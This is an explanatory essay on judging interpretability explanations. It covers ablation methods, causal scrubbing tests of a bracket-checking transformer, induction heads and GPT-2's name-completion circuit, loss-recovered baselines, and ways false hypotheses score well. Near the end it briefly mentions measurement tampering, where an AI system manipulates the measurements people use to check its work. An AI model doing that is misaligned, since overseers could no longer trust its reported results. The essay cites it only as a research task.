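| Greater-Than (complete a year so that it is later than another) | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Docstring (complete the documentation of a Python function) | 5.6% | 12.7% | 18.6% |
| Acronym (predict the letters of an acronym) | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

On Greater-Than, choosing the circuit with the better zero-ablation score was less reliable than choosing at random. In the misranked pairs, the chosen circuit's behaviour was about 25 percentage points worse on average. But zero ablation isn't always the least reliable method. When Geng and colleagues compared altered IOI circuits with the published one, mean ablation misranked 33.9% of the pairs and zero ablation misranked 3.9%.

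Resampling had an advantage in this comparison because Geng and colleagues also used it to measure behaviour on the new prompts. A different measure might narrow the gap. Even with this advantage, resampling misranked some pairs on all 14 tasks. Among circuits that four automatic methods had found in the ordinary language models, it misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs. This may be partly because closeness of probabilities and agreement of answers are different measures, since a tiny change in probabilities can flip the answer when two tokens are nearly tied.

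Geng and colleagues also attribute the misrankings to the circuit receiving some of its inputs from other prompts. Restoring selected signals from the intact model reversed 96 of 100 persistent misrankings. This supports their explanation, but the 96% rate does not apply to misrankings in general because they chose both the cases and the signals.

### What circuit studies use now

Circuit studies from 2025 and 2026 do not all use the same ablation, but matched prompts remain common. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies why language models make mistakes with closing brackets, takes its replacements from altered versions of each prompt. It counts a circuit as faithful if the circuit accounts for, on average, 90% of the model's logit for the correct token.

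*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* tried resampling activations between matched prompts but abandoned it. Good scores were much easier to get, but the circuits were unsatisfying. If a component's activation varies between pairs of prompts but not within a pair, swapping activations within the pair leaves it unchanged, so the test misses the component even if the task depends on it. Mean ablation detects such components, and the paper reports that it gives much more complete circuits. The paper also argues that using the mean instead of resampling doesn't reduce faithfulness too much.

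Mean ablation can also preserve too much information. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026) looked for the circuit behind each mathematical operation in a transformer that finds formulas to fit data. For addition and multiplication, mean ablation produced circuits with no components, and the study excluded them. This is possibly because an average over prompts that all call for addition already contains the instruction to add. The study used both mean ablation and resampling for most other operations.

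Practical convenience also influences the choice of ablation. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) ran zero and mean ablation on each model and reported whichever gave the smallest circuits. Its sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections than ordinary models. Since zero and mean ablation can require different circuits for the same task, the choice could explain part of the smaller differences, but probably not a 97-fold one.

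*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) resamples the connections outside the circuit and treats the result as an upper bound on how well the circuit would do alone. An upper bound makes sense because activations from other prompts still supply whatever all the prompts have in common.

*CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, gives one score for patching with altered prompts and another for zero or mean ablation, because the choice of ablation can reverse the ranking of circuit-finding methods. If a circuit does well on only one score, the researcher knows that the result depends on what replaced the original activations.

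*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) goes further by requiring a proof that the circuit's output stays within a set bound for every replacement value in a continuous range. Circuits found with zero or mean ablation often failed this check. The paper's own method builds the proof into the search, so all its circuits pass. They are about the same size as the others, but the search needs more computation. This guarantee doesn't depend on how often each value occurs. In the *s* × *a*² model, a circuit that omits *a* would fail if the range included 0, even though it passes under resampling.

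## Two claims put to the test: a bracket checker and induction heads

Redwood Research published causal scrubbing with two worked examples. The first tests an explanation of a small network that checks brackets, which the group had already analyzed by other methods. The second tests the standard account of induction heads. Both explanations were partly wrong, and the scores helped the researchers find the errors.

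### The bracket checker

The network is a transformer with three layers and two attention heads per layer. It receives a sequence of up to 40 round brackets and classifies it as balanced or unbalanced. Its heads can collect information from both earlier and later positions. It gives its answer at position zero, which holds a start marker before the first bracket. The tests used random sequences, about 26% of them balanced. The network classified 99.99% of the sequences correctly, with a loss of 0.0003.

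One way to solve the task is to read from right to left, adding one for each closing bracket and subtracting one for each opening bracket. The running total is the nesting depth. A sequence is balanced if the depth never goes negative and ends at zero.

| Sequence | Depth, from right to left | Ends at zero? | Never negative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | 1, 2, 1, 0 | yes | yes |
|)) | 1, 2, 3, 2 | no | yes |
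|)( | −1, 0, 1, 0 | yes | no |

The researchers thought the network did nearly this, but with proportions instead of a running total. One first-layer head, which we can call the averaging head, spreads its attention roughly evenly over the current bracket and all later ones, so its output reflects the share that are opening brackets. If the share over the whole sequence is exactly half, there are as many opening brackets as closing ones. If the share from any position to the end is above half, the depth at that position is negative.

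They turned this account into three claims:

- Only three heads pass important information directly to the answer. Two "counting heads" carry whether the sequence has equal numbers of both brackets and starts with an opening one. A "depth head" carries whether the depth ever goes negative.
- The counting heads depend only on position one, where they use the first bracket and the averaging head's output.
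- The depth head uses every position, and what matters at each is whether the depth is negative there.

A score of 100% means the original loss, and 0% means a loss of 4.30, which results from shuffling the network's answers among the inputs. Each test used 2,000 scrubbed inputs.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Roles of the three heads, without the check for an opening start | 0.52 | 88% |
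| Roles of the three heads | 0.30 | 93% |
| Roles, plus the source of the counting heads' information | 0.53 | 88% |
| Roles, plus the depth at each position | 0.68 | 84% |
| All three claims | 1.22 | 72% |

The check for an opening start is logically redundant. If a sequence has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but starts with a closing one, its depth goes negative somewhere, so the depth test rejects it anyway. The hypothesis gives the right answer on every input with or without the check, so the network's answers alone can't show which version correctly describes how it works.

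Without the check, the hypothesis allows the output of a counting head that should carry "equal numbers" to be replaced with its output on ")(()", which has two brackets of each kind. But the counting heads produce evidence of imbalance on such sequences. Ruling out this swap reduced the loss on balanced sequences from 1.31 to 0.65.

The researchers noted that they could not have known from the 88% alone that anything was missing. Checking for equal numbers of opening and closing brackets gives the same answer on most inputs as also checking that the sequence starts with an opening bracket, so the wrong feature still scores well.

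### Why more specific claims scored lower

Adding the claim about position one lowered the score from 93% to 88%. The researchers then tested how much of the 88% depended on the averaging head by replacing its output on the paths to the counting heads with its output on a random input. The score fell only to 84%. The averaging head contributes, but most of the 88% comes from other parts of the hypothesis, so that score is weak evidence for the head's role.

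The researchers also tested how the averaging head represents the proportion. They split its output into the part predicted from the proportion and the remainder, then swapped the remainders freely. The score stayed at 88%, which supports the claim that the head encodes the proportion along one direction in its activation.

The claim about depth was harder to satisfy because, under it, the depth head's input at each position can come from a different sequence. The head signals imbalance if it finds a failure at any position, so one bad replacement can make the answer wrong. If each of 40 replacements independently had a 2% chance of falsely indicating a failure, about 55% of balanced sequences would receive at least one such replacement.

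The first version of this claim recovered 77%, with a loss of 3.61 on balanced sequences. The score fell short partly because the averaging head also gives some attention to earlier brackets, so its output isn't exactly the share of opening brackets from that position onwards. When the researchers adjusted the formula to include earlier brackets, the score rose to 84%.

The test of all three claims, which mixes up to 51 inputs in one run, gave a loss of 1.22. This is almost exactly the sum of the losses from testing the two detailed claims separately, 0.53 and 0.68. A more specific hypothesis permits more swaps, often several layers deep, and each small mistake in the hypothesis gives those swaps another way to raise the loss.

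One change made the 77% hypothesis more specific but raised its score to 84%. The input to the depth head is a sum of several terms, and the researchers drew these terms from separate sequences, which weakened the false alarms. They did not accept the improvement as real, because the same hypothesis also permits drawing all the terms from one sequence, which brings the false alarms back.

The final hypothesis probably also leaves out a path. Early evidence suggested that another head, which the hypothesis treats as unimportant, detects some negative depths and passes this information to a counting head. Whether 72% is a good score depends partly on the choice of baseline.

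### Testing the standard account of induction

The second model has two layers of eight attention heads, with only normalisation between them. The researchers ran it on "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley" and looked for second-layer heads that attend to whatever followed the previous occurrence of the current token. They found two, along with a first-layer head that mostly attends to the previous token.

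*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the post on this experiment, uses ordinary web text but measures the loss only after tokens where copying from earlier in the text tends to predict better than knowing which token usually comes next. The researchers did not check whether copying would give the right answer in each case, so a complete explanation also has to cover when the heads copy and when they don't.

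The model's loss on this dataset was 0.160. Giving the two induction heads a different, randomly chosen text raised it to 0.213, which was defined as a score of 0%. The rest of the model still works normally at 0%, so the scores measure only the part of the performance that depends on these two heads.

An attention head computes a query at the current position and a key and a value at each position it can attend to. It attends most to positions whose keys match the query, and copies information from their values. In these terms, the standard account of the "Mrs Dalloway" example consists of three statements:

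- The query contains the current token, "Mrs".
- The key at "Dalloway" contains the token before it, also "Mrs", which the previous-token head supplied.
- The value at "Dalloway" contains the token "Dalloway" itself.

The researchers tested each statement by replacing every other input to the query, key or value with one from another text. They then tested all three statements together and revised the hypothesis several times.

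| Hypothesis | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the typical effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Use the last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Leave four first-layer heads intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Describe three of those heads more simply | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
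| Allow for exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard account scored 35%, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194. Its weakest part was the claim about the query, "the head looks for the current token", although this sounds like the least controversial of the three.

In every row, the combined score is within two percentage points of the product of the three separate scores. For the standard account, the product is 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. This is roughly what we would expect if the errors compound. An accurate value, for example, helps little when a poor query directs attention to the wrong place.

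### What each refinement added

Many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and add a transformed version of it to the running total. The induction heads seem to rely on this version as well as the original. The first refinement included these contributions but took the first-layer attention patterns from another text. This tested the claim that the heads' typical effect matters but changes in their attention from text to text do not. The score rose from 35% to 62%.

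**The match involves more than one token.** The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley". At a later "urs", both that token and the "D" before it match the earlier name. This is stronger evidence that "ley" comes next than a match on "urs" alone. Including the current token and the two before it raised the score to 76%. The researchers tried other sets of positions, and this was the smallest that captured nearly all of the effect.

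Some heads attend to copies of the current token. At the word "Democratic", one first-layer head attends to that word and to every earlier "Democratic". First-layer heads receive only the tokens, so a copy supplies the same information as the current token. But the copies are in different places in each text, so an attention pattern borrowed from another text points to the wrong places. When the researchers left three such heads and the previous-token head untouched, the score rose to 91%.

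They weren't satisfied with this, because a hypothesis that leaves four heads untouched explains little about how those heads work. They went back to the 76% hypothesis and changed only the queries. For these, they replaced the output of each of the three copy-attending heads with what it would be if the head attended only to the current token, plus a remainder from another text. Tested alone, the queries scored 97%, against 98% with the heads intact, so the simple description captures almost everything that matters for the queries. The combined score was 86%, a loss of about 0.167. That is lower than the earlier 91%, but it supports a more informative explanation.

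The previous-token head has exceptions. In "I've", the curly apostrophe takes up two tokens, and at "ve" the head skips them and attends to "I". It also behaves differently after "a" or "an", and at a full stop or the word "to". An extra hypothesis sorted positions into typical and atypical ones and allowed the head's attention to be swapped only within each group. This raised the score from 86% to 89%, even though the atypical group mixes several behaviours.

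The standard account was therefore incomplete, but the heads do attend to what followed an earlier match and copy it. Shlegeris concluded in his review that induction heads are not the simple circuit many people had claimed. The percentages come from one small model and a selected set of tokens, and the researchers found that the same hypotheses recover less of the loss when the test includes all tokens.

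### The name-completion circuit in GPT-2

Indirect object identification (IOI) was a harder case because it involves a general language model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) explained how GPT-2 small does this task with a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. Variengien later tested the circuit with causal scrubbing, measuring how much of the logit difference between the right and wrong names remained after scrubbing.

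The first test kept the circuit's heads and the connections between them, and took the other heads' activations from a matched prompt with different names. It exempted the MLPs, the layers that process each position separately, because explaining them was outside the original study's scope. The circuit retained 50% of the gap. The second test restricted the paths through the MLPs and kept only direct connections between heads inside the circuit, which then retained 22% of the gap.

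Both scores are far below the 87% that the circuit got with mean ablation. Variengien says this is because resampling does more damage than mean ablation on this task, and because causal scrubbing tests particular paths instead of whole heads. In the original test, a head in the circuit received the correct output of earlier circuit heads even through paths that the explanation left out.

The results varied a lot between prompts, with standard deviations of 57 and 64 percentage points. With 100 prompts, the standard error of each average is about 6 points, which is small compared with the drop from 87% to 50%. Variengien took the scores to mean that the explanation was worse than the 87% had suggested, but not bad enough to cast serious doubt on the original claims. The circuit may still be one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, with many other paths contributing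 in ways that are hard to summarise.

This is a common difficulty. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that even if researchers find the main mechanism of a behaviour, components outside it may handle unusual cases or make the computation more robust.

### Later applications

Explanations of small networks with well-defined tasks have done better. One example is the separate implementation that found good results on modular arithmetic. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues, 2024) provides another. It studied a six-layer model that finds paths through trees. The model receives the connections of a 16-node tree, the root as a starting point, and a goal, and has to write out the path from the root to the goal. It solved 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

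They hypothesized that the model works backwards from the goal. The first layer gathers information about each connection, and each later layer moves one step closer to the root. The head in layer four, for example, should output the node three steps above the goal. If so, its output on one tree should work equally well on any other tree with the same node in that position.

For paths of up to five steps, these swaps left close to 100% of the model's performance, where 0% is the performance of a model that gives every token the same probability. On longer paths, the claim still described the first four layers well, but swaps in the last two layers made the model give high probability to wrong answers. Brinkmann and colleagues found that for these longer paths the model also works backwards from other nodes in parallel and combines the partial paths at the end. They swapped the heads' outputs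 layer by layer, which is a less demanding test than making every permitted swap together.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026) uses a related test. It gives a model extra training to concentrate a behaviour in a smaller circuit. It then tests the explanation by Wang and colleagues by swapping the information that their algorithm assigns to the subject-inhibition heads, which steer later heads away from the repeated name. If the explanation is right, the swap should flip the answer.

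After the extra training, the answer flipped as predicted in 93% of pairs. The rate was 3% for a random set of connections of the same size and 0% for a deliberately false hypothesis, so making swaps does not automatically produce a high rate. But the rate for the unmodified model was only 64.5%. The extra training seems to have made the published explanation more accurate, so the 93% is weak evidence of how well the explanation describes the original model.

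In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI simplified models by training them so that most weights are zero. According to the causal scrubbing work, an explanation of a feature must either account for how strongly it activates or claim that the strength doesn't matter. The researchers tested whether the strength matters by allowing each component in a circuit only two values. Many circuits could still do their tasks, although the results were noisy. One component needed three values, one each for positions outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list.

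That component belongs to a circuit that decides whether to close one or two levels of brackets in Python code. Like the bracket checker, the circuit uses an average. One head averages a signal for opening brackets over the text so far, and a later head checks whether the result is high enough to indicate a nested list. The researchers predicted that a long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. This happened in the sparse model, and also in ordinary models of similar ability.

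## Reading the fraction of loss recovered

The full explanation of the bracket checker scored 72%, and the standard account of induction scored 35%. Each score is the position of a scrubbed loss between two reference losses. Those reference losses differ between the experiments, so the scores don't show which network the researchers understood better.

### The formula and its baseline

The fraction of loss recovered is

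(scrubbed loss − baseline loss) / (model loss − baseline loss).

The fraction of loss recovered is 100% if the swaps leave the model's loss unchanged and 0% if they raise it to the baseline. The bracket checker has a loss of 0.0003, its baseline is 4.30, and the full explanation gave a scrubbed loss of 1.22. The fraction is therefore (1.22 − 4.30) / (0.0003 − 4.30), or 72%.

Redwood Research chose shuffled outputs as the baseline because it wanted to explain why the network makes its particular guesses. The hypothesis that outputs are unrelated to inputs explains nothing about those guesses. It permits every swap of the output, which amounts to shuffling, so it scores 0%.

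Scores can fall outside the range from 0% to 100%. Suppose a model has a loss of 0.2 and its shuffled baseline has a loss of 1.2. A scrubbed loss of 0.1 gives 110%, which can happen if the swaps remove something that was hurting the model. A scrubbed loss of 1.4 gives −20%, which requires the swaps to make the model confidently wrong more often than shuffling does.

Redwood Research warned that the percentage means little as a fraction and offered it to make the arithmetic of comparing losses easier. But a score closer to 100% means that the hypothesis's predictions fit the model better, so the percentage is useful for ranking hypotheses about one model, as long as the dataset and the baseline stay the same.

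Comparisons between experiments are much harder. In the induction experiment, 0% was the loss after the two induction heads received a random text, so the scale ran only from 0.213 to 0.160. One percentage point on that scale is about 0.0005 units of loss, compared with 0.043 on the bracket scale, which is roughly 80 times as much. The narrow scale makes sense for a question about two heads. If the researchers had instead used the loss from shuffling the model's outputs as their baseline, and that loss had been 3, then giving both heads a random text would still have "recovered" 98%.

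### The bracket checker against a constant guess

About 26% of the sequences in the bracket tests are balanced. A program that never looks at the sequence and always gives "balanced" a probability of 26% has a loss of

−(0.26 ln 0.26 + 0.74 ln 0.74) = 0.573.

A constant guess has a loss of 0.573, less than half the full explanation's 1.22. One of the researchers pointed this out in a comment under the results and wrote that the original post should probably have included the comparison. With the constant guess as the baseline, the full explanation scores (1.22 − 0.573) / (0.0003 − 0.573), or −113%.

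The same calculation changes the other scores too:

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Score, shuffled baseline | Score, constant-guess baseline | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roles of the three heads, without the check for an opening start | 0.52 | 88% | 9% | 88% |
| Roles of the three heads | 0.30 | 93% | 48% | 91% |
| Roles, plus the source of the counting heads' information | 0.53 | 88% | 8% | 87% |
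| Roles, plus the depth at each position | 0.68 | 84% | −19% | 88% |
| All three claims | 1.22 | 72% | −113% | 82% |
| Constant guess, for comparison | 0.573 | 87% | 0% | 74% |

The hypotheses rank in the same order on both scales, but their scores look much better on the published one. A constant guess would get 87% on that scale, which is higher than the scores of two of the five hypotheses. Two others score 8% and 9% on the other scale, with standard errors of about 7 points, so they may be no better than the constant guess either.

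The shuffled loss is so high because the network is extremely confident. After shuffling, it gets about 39% of sequences wrong. For the overall average to reach 4.30, the loss on those sequences must average about 11, which corresponds to giving the right label a probability of one in 60,000. The constant guess has no such losses because it is never confident.

The researcher who made the comparison still thought the 72% was meaningful. Resampling preserves the variation in the activations, so the scrubbed network remains about as confident as before and incurs a high loss for each mistake. The researcher expected that multiplying the network's log-probability by one constant and adding another, both chosen to minimize the loss, would bring the loss well below that of a constant guess.

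The accuracies support this. The scrubbed network gives the right answer 82% of the time, while always answering "unbalanced" is right 74% of the time. If we keep only the scrubbed network's answers and give each a probability of 82%, the loss is −(0.82 ln 0.82 + 0.18 ln 0.18), or 0.47, and the score against the constant guess rises from −113% to 18%. This correction is crude because it ignores how the network's confidence varies between answers, so a better one could score higher. The explanation captures something real about the network, though 18% is far below 72%.

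Tao Lin, a co-author of Redwood Research's results posts, didn't object to evaluating models in ways that make them look worse than a constant guess. But Lin thought nobody else should be expected to care about such numbers without very extensive justification, including adversarial tests. This seems right for results that outsiders will read. The shuffled baseline is useful for studying why a confident network answers as it does, but a reader who sees only "72%" can't tell that ignoring the input would give a lower loss.

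### Why 90% need not mean nine tenths of the mechanism

A score of 90% would mean that we understand nine tenths of how the mechanism works only if each part contributed its own share of the loss and the shares added up.

The scores of an explanation's parts often don't add up to the score of the whole. In the earlier three-bit model, each of the two relevant bits scores 0% alone on a scale from chance to perfect accuracy, and the pair scores 100%. Redundant parts have the opposite effect. If two components carry the same information and either is enough, an explanation that includes only one can score 100% while omitting the other. The induction scores didn't add up either, since the combined score was close to the product of the three separate ones.

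Scores can also change little when the researcher leaves out part of a circuit. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* reports that removing 20% of the connections from two published circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model.

**Simple regularities can account for much of the recovered loss.** Suppose a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a loss of 3. Giving every token the same probability produces a loss of 10.8. If a table of how often each token follows the one before it has a loss of 5, it recovers (10.8 − 5) / (10.8 − 3), or 74%, with the uniform guess as the baseline. An explanation could reach the same score by covering only these pairs of tokens. Anything the model has learned about facts, reasoning or long-range grammar would be in the other 26%.

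**Rare behaviour hardly changes an average.** Suppose a model does something unusual on one input in 10,000, and the explanation misses it completely, adding 5 to the loss on each such input. The average loss rises by 0.0005, about a hundredth of a percentage point on the bracket scale. A test with 2,000 inputs would have only an 18% chance of including any of these inputs. One use Redwood Research had in mind was assessing arguments that a model will behave badly in ways too rare for random sampling to find. An average over random samples is not a good measure for this purpose, whatever the baseline.

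An average can also hide a failure on a common kind of input. The first hypothesis in the table scored 88%, but on balanced sequences, which make up a quarter of the dataset, the scrubbed network's loss was 1.31. That is hardly better than the constant guess, which ignores the brackets and has a loss of 1.35 on those sequences.

### Comparing outputs instead of losses

A reader of the posts questioned whether loss was the right quantity to compare. The reader imagined a network that has learned sin(x) and a researcher who tests it on data where the correct answer is always 0. If the scrubbed network outputs cos(x) instead, its average squared error over a full cycle is unchanged. The hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss even though the swaps have changed nearly every output.

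A researcher could prevent this by comparing the scrubbed output with the original output on each input, which also works on unlabelled data. Redwood Research preferred average loss because part of a model's behaviour may be noise, and matching the full pattern of outputs would require explaining the noise too. A network with random weights is the extreme case. It does nothing interesting, so its performance needs little explanation, but reproducing its exact outputs would require an account of every weight.

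Whether to compare losses or outputs depends on the question. An explanation of why a model performs well can leave out the model's random errors. But those errors matter if the researcher wants to predict what the model will do on a particular input, so comparing outputs is more relevant in that case.

### Loss as an amount of training compute

Researchers working on sparse autoencoders ran into the same difficulty with baselines. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned set. To see how much the rewriting leaves out, researchers put the reconstructed activations back into the model and measure its loss. They commonly report the fraction of loss recovered relative to zero ablation, a baseline in which the original activations are set to zero.

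Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) objected in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that this baseline is far too easy to beat. They worked with the residual stream, the running total that carries information from layer to layer. Setting it to zero does so much damage that even a very poor reconstruction gets a high score.

"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" proposes measuring how much training compute a language model would need to match the loss of a model with an autoencoder inserted. When the paper's largest autoencoder, with 16 million features, was inserted into GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss relative to zero ablation. But the resulting loss matched that of a language model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

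Both figures can be correct. Suppose, for example, that the original model has a loss of 2.0, zero ablation raises it to 7.6, and the autoencoder raises it only to 2.1. The fraction recovered is (7.6 − 2.1) / (7.6 − 2.0), or 98.2%. If a model trained with a tenth of the compute also has a loss of 2.1, the same result is 10% on the compute scale. The last small reductions in a language model's loss take most of the training, so an increase of 0.1 can represent a large drop in ability.

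The compute scale has a clear practical meaning, but it requires a series of similar models trained with different amounts of compute. It also suits general text better than narrow tasks. The scrubbed bracket checker couldn't be placed on the scale, because its loss of 1.22 is well above the 0.69 of a model that gives both answers a probability of 50%. Two models with equal loss may also be good at different things, so the figure doesn't show which abilities the autoencoder damaged.

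Zero ablation is still used as a baseline. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports loss recovered relative to zero ablation for the small language model Pythia-70M, along with reconstruction error and the share of features that never activate. This baseline is reasonable for comparing autoencoders trained on the same layer of the same model. The loss under zero ablation can differ between layers or models, so the same percentage may represent very different increases in loss.

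### Faithfulness scores for circuits

Circuit studies often use a similar ratio under the name "faithfulness":

(circuit's score − fully ablated model's score) / (full model's score − fully ablated model's score).

The score can be an accuracy, a probability or a gap between logits, and this choice affects the percentage as much as the baseline does. On the name-completion task IOI, Variengien's two tests left 50% and 22% of the logit gap between the right and wrong names. To see what such figures could mean on other scales, suppose the full model has a gap of 4 on every prompt and only the two names have any probability:

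| Logit gap | Share of gap retained | Probability of the right name | Loss recovered, with a 50% guess as baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 88% | 84% |
| 0.88 | 22% | 71% | 51% |

Accuracy is 100% in every row because the correct name always scores highest. On real prompts the gap varies, so some answers would flip. Still, a circuit that keeps half the gap may keep much more than half the performance.

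The ratio can exceed 100%, so researchers who look for the highest score will prefer a circuit that exaggerates the model's behaviour to one that reproduces it. They can avoid this by measuring the distance from 100% in either direction.

A comparison with a random set of connections, like the one in *Circuit Condensation* (2026), helps a reader more than a fixed threshold, such as the 90% in *Failure by Interference* (2025), because it shows what score to expect from a circuit chosen at random. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns questions of this kind into formal statistical tests and provides software to run them.

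### Judging an explanation by its use

A few months after publication, one of the method's authors commented on Redwood Research's main post that their biggest regret about the research was having believed that they knew how to interpret these scores. The author mentioned results "like 20% and 50%" for the induction and bracket explanations, which is lower than most of the published figures, and couldn't tell whether such a score meant that an explanation was basically wrong, or mostly right but missing various minor factors.

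The author would have been inclined to accept an explanation that scored 95% as basically correct. The lower scores suggested that the explanations were partly correct, but it was unclear how to measure partial correctness or how much of it would be enough. The author thought the explanations might already be good enough to help with aligning AI systems, but might also be too incomplete to help at all. Even a score of 95% depends on the baseline, as the autoencoder's 98.2% shows.

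The comment proposes judging explanations by what people can do with them. For example, an explanation might help someone construct inputs that fool the model, or tell apart cases where the model reaches its answer by different mechanisms. Researchers would still use the causal scrubbing score to search for explanations, but they would judge the project's success by these tasks. The author compares this to language models, which developers train to predict web text but judge largely by whether they write plausible text.

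Shlegeris went further in his later review. He thought faithful explanations of anything beyond toy models were infeasible, so measuring faithfulness no longer seemed very important to him. He recommended that people who work with model internals measure performance on practical tasks instead. His examples included weak-to-strong generalisation, where a strong model has to learn well from a weaker model's labels, and detecting measurement tampering, where an AI system manipulates the measurements people use to check its work.

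The bracket checker would suit a test of this kind. Its training data included deliberately difficult sequences, which the network struggles with. Redwood Research left these sequences out of the causal scrubbing tests, partly because it is easier to explain a behaviour that the network really has. A good explanation should help predict which difficult sequences the network gets wrong. The OpenAI researchers made this kind of prediction about long lists in sparse transformers.

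Practical tests also need baselines. If an explanation helps someone find ten inputs that a model gets wrong, but a simple automatic search finds a hundred in the same time, the explanation has added little. Success at one task is also limited evidence about another. Knowing that long lists cause errors in a bracket circuit helps with constructing hard inputs, but the rest of the explanation could still be wrong. Practical tests work best when someone already knows what the explanation is for. The causal scrubbing score is faster and more specific for choosing between two similar hypotheses during a project.

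### What to report with the score

A reader can't recover most of this information from the percentage, so the researcher should also give:

- the model's loss, the scrubbed loss and the baseline loss, so that readers can try another baseline;
- the loss and accuracy of the best guess that ignores the input;
- the number of scrubbed inputs and the standard error;
- separate results for each important kind of input, and the largest changes on individual inputs, since errors in opposite directions can cancel in an average;
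- the dataset and the permitted swaps, including whether unimportant parts share a random input;
- the scores of rival hypotheses, such as a random circuit of the same size or a version that differs in a single claim.

For the full explanation of the bracket checker, the scrubbed loss was 1.22 ± 0.07 on 2,000 inputs. The loss was 0.0003 for the original network, 0.573 for a constant guess and 4.30 for shuffled outputs. The scrubbed network's accuracy was 82%, compared with 74% for always answering "unbalanced".

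## How a false claim can score well, and the checks that catch it

A false claim can score well even when the score is fully reported. If the swaps remove a correlation that was hurting the model's performance, the resulting improvement can hide damage elsewhere.

Redwood Research warned of this from the start and offered no guarantee that causal scrubbing would reject an importantly false hypothesis. The developers suspected that no efficient procedure could reject every false explanation. Four kinds of error are known to raise the score, and different checks expose them. (A true claim that explains very little is a separate problem.)

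### Parts that work against the answer

A model may learn a heuristic that usually works, along with other parts that suppress it where it fails. In GPT-2's name-completion circuit, for example, some heads raise the logit of the right name while "negative name mover heads" lower it. If the heuristic works on every input in the dataset, suppressing it only hurts performance. When a hypothesis leaves out the opposing heads, the swaps disrupt them, and the heuristic looks stronger than it is.

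Suppose the main heads add 3 to the gap between the right and wrong names, some helper heads add 1, and some opposing heads subtract 1. The full gap is 3. A researcher claims that only the main heads matter. The test replaces the other heads' activations with ones from sentences about other people, so those heads no longer affect the gap. The gap stays at 3, so the claim scores 100% despite missing two groups of heads.

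The researcher can check this by restoring the omitted heads one group at a time:

| Heads that keep their own activations | Gap | Share of the full gap |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 3 | 100% |
| Main and helper | 4 | 133% |
| Main and opposing | 2 | 67% |
| All | 3 | 100% |

If the omitted heads didn't matter, every row would be the same. Restoring all of them at once shows nothing, and neither does checking each sentence separately, because the gap is always 3 both before and after the swaps.

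The real circuit also behaves irregularly. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* removed more and more of its connections, starting with those that seemed to matter least, and the circuit's match with the full model did not get steadily worse. The paper points to mechanisms such as the negative heads as a reason.

### Noise drawn in separate pieces

A network can represent more features than it has neurons by letting several features share a neuron, at the cost of some interference between them. Consider a model with two independent inputs, x1 and x2, each with mean 0 and variance 1. It should output x1² + x2², but it has only one neuron and outputs

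(c·x1 + d·x2)² = c²x1² + d²x2² + 2cd·x1x2.

The last term is interference, which has mean zero and variance 4c²d². If c and d are both 1, the other two terms are exactly right, so the model's average squared error equals the variance of the interference, which is 4.

An honest hypothesis is that the first two terms matter and the interference is noise. Under this hypothesis, we can replace the interference with its value on another input. The errors then fall on different inputs but are just as large on average, so the loss stays at 4.

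Now suppose the researcher writes the interference as cd·x1x2 + cd·x1x2. The function is the same, but the two halves can now come from different inputs. Each half has variance c²d², so their sum has variance 2c²d², and the loss falls from 4 to 2. For the same reason, the total of two dice varies less than double the result of one die. With k equal pieces the variance is 4c²d²/k, so a hundred pieces would almost eliminate the noise.

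Nothing about the model has improved. But the hypothesis could now omit something whose loss would add 2, and still score 100%.

Redwood Research's rule on sharing random inputs prevents this error when the pieces feed the same node, but not when they feed different nodes. The error occurred with the bracket checker, whose score rose from 77% to 84% when the researchers drew the terms of a sum from separate sequences.

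To check for this error, the researcher can repeat the test with the pieces sharing one input. If the score gets worse, the earlier result depended on splitting the noise. Comparing the scrubbed outputs with the original outputs would be misleading here, because their average squared difference is 8 under the honest hypothesis and 6 after the split, so the split version looks closer to the model.

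### Answers that leak in through the swaps

An interpretation graph can compute anything from the input, including things the network can't. Because the procedure uses the graph's values to choose replacement inputs, its choices can give the network information about the right answer.

The developers' example is a guessing game. The input is a number and a mode, EASY or HARD, which are equally common. The task is to give the last bit of the number's hash, a scrambled version of the number that the model doesn't know how to compute. It can answer 0, 1 or "I don't know", for these points:

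| Mode | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASY | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| HARD | 10 | −20 | 0 |

The best strategy is to guess in EASY mode, for an average of 0.5 points, and to say "I don't know" in HARD mode, where guessing would average −5. The model does this and averages 0.25 points overall.

One false hypothesis is that the model outputs its guess in EASY mode and the correct answer in HARD mode. Causal scrubbing replaces each input with a random one that has the same output under the hypothesis. For an output of 1, half of the possible replacements are EASY numbers on which the model guesses 1, and half are HARD numbers whose correct answer is 1.

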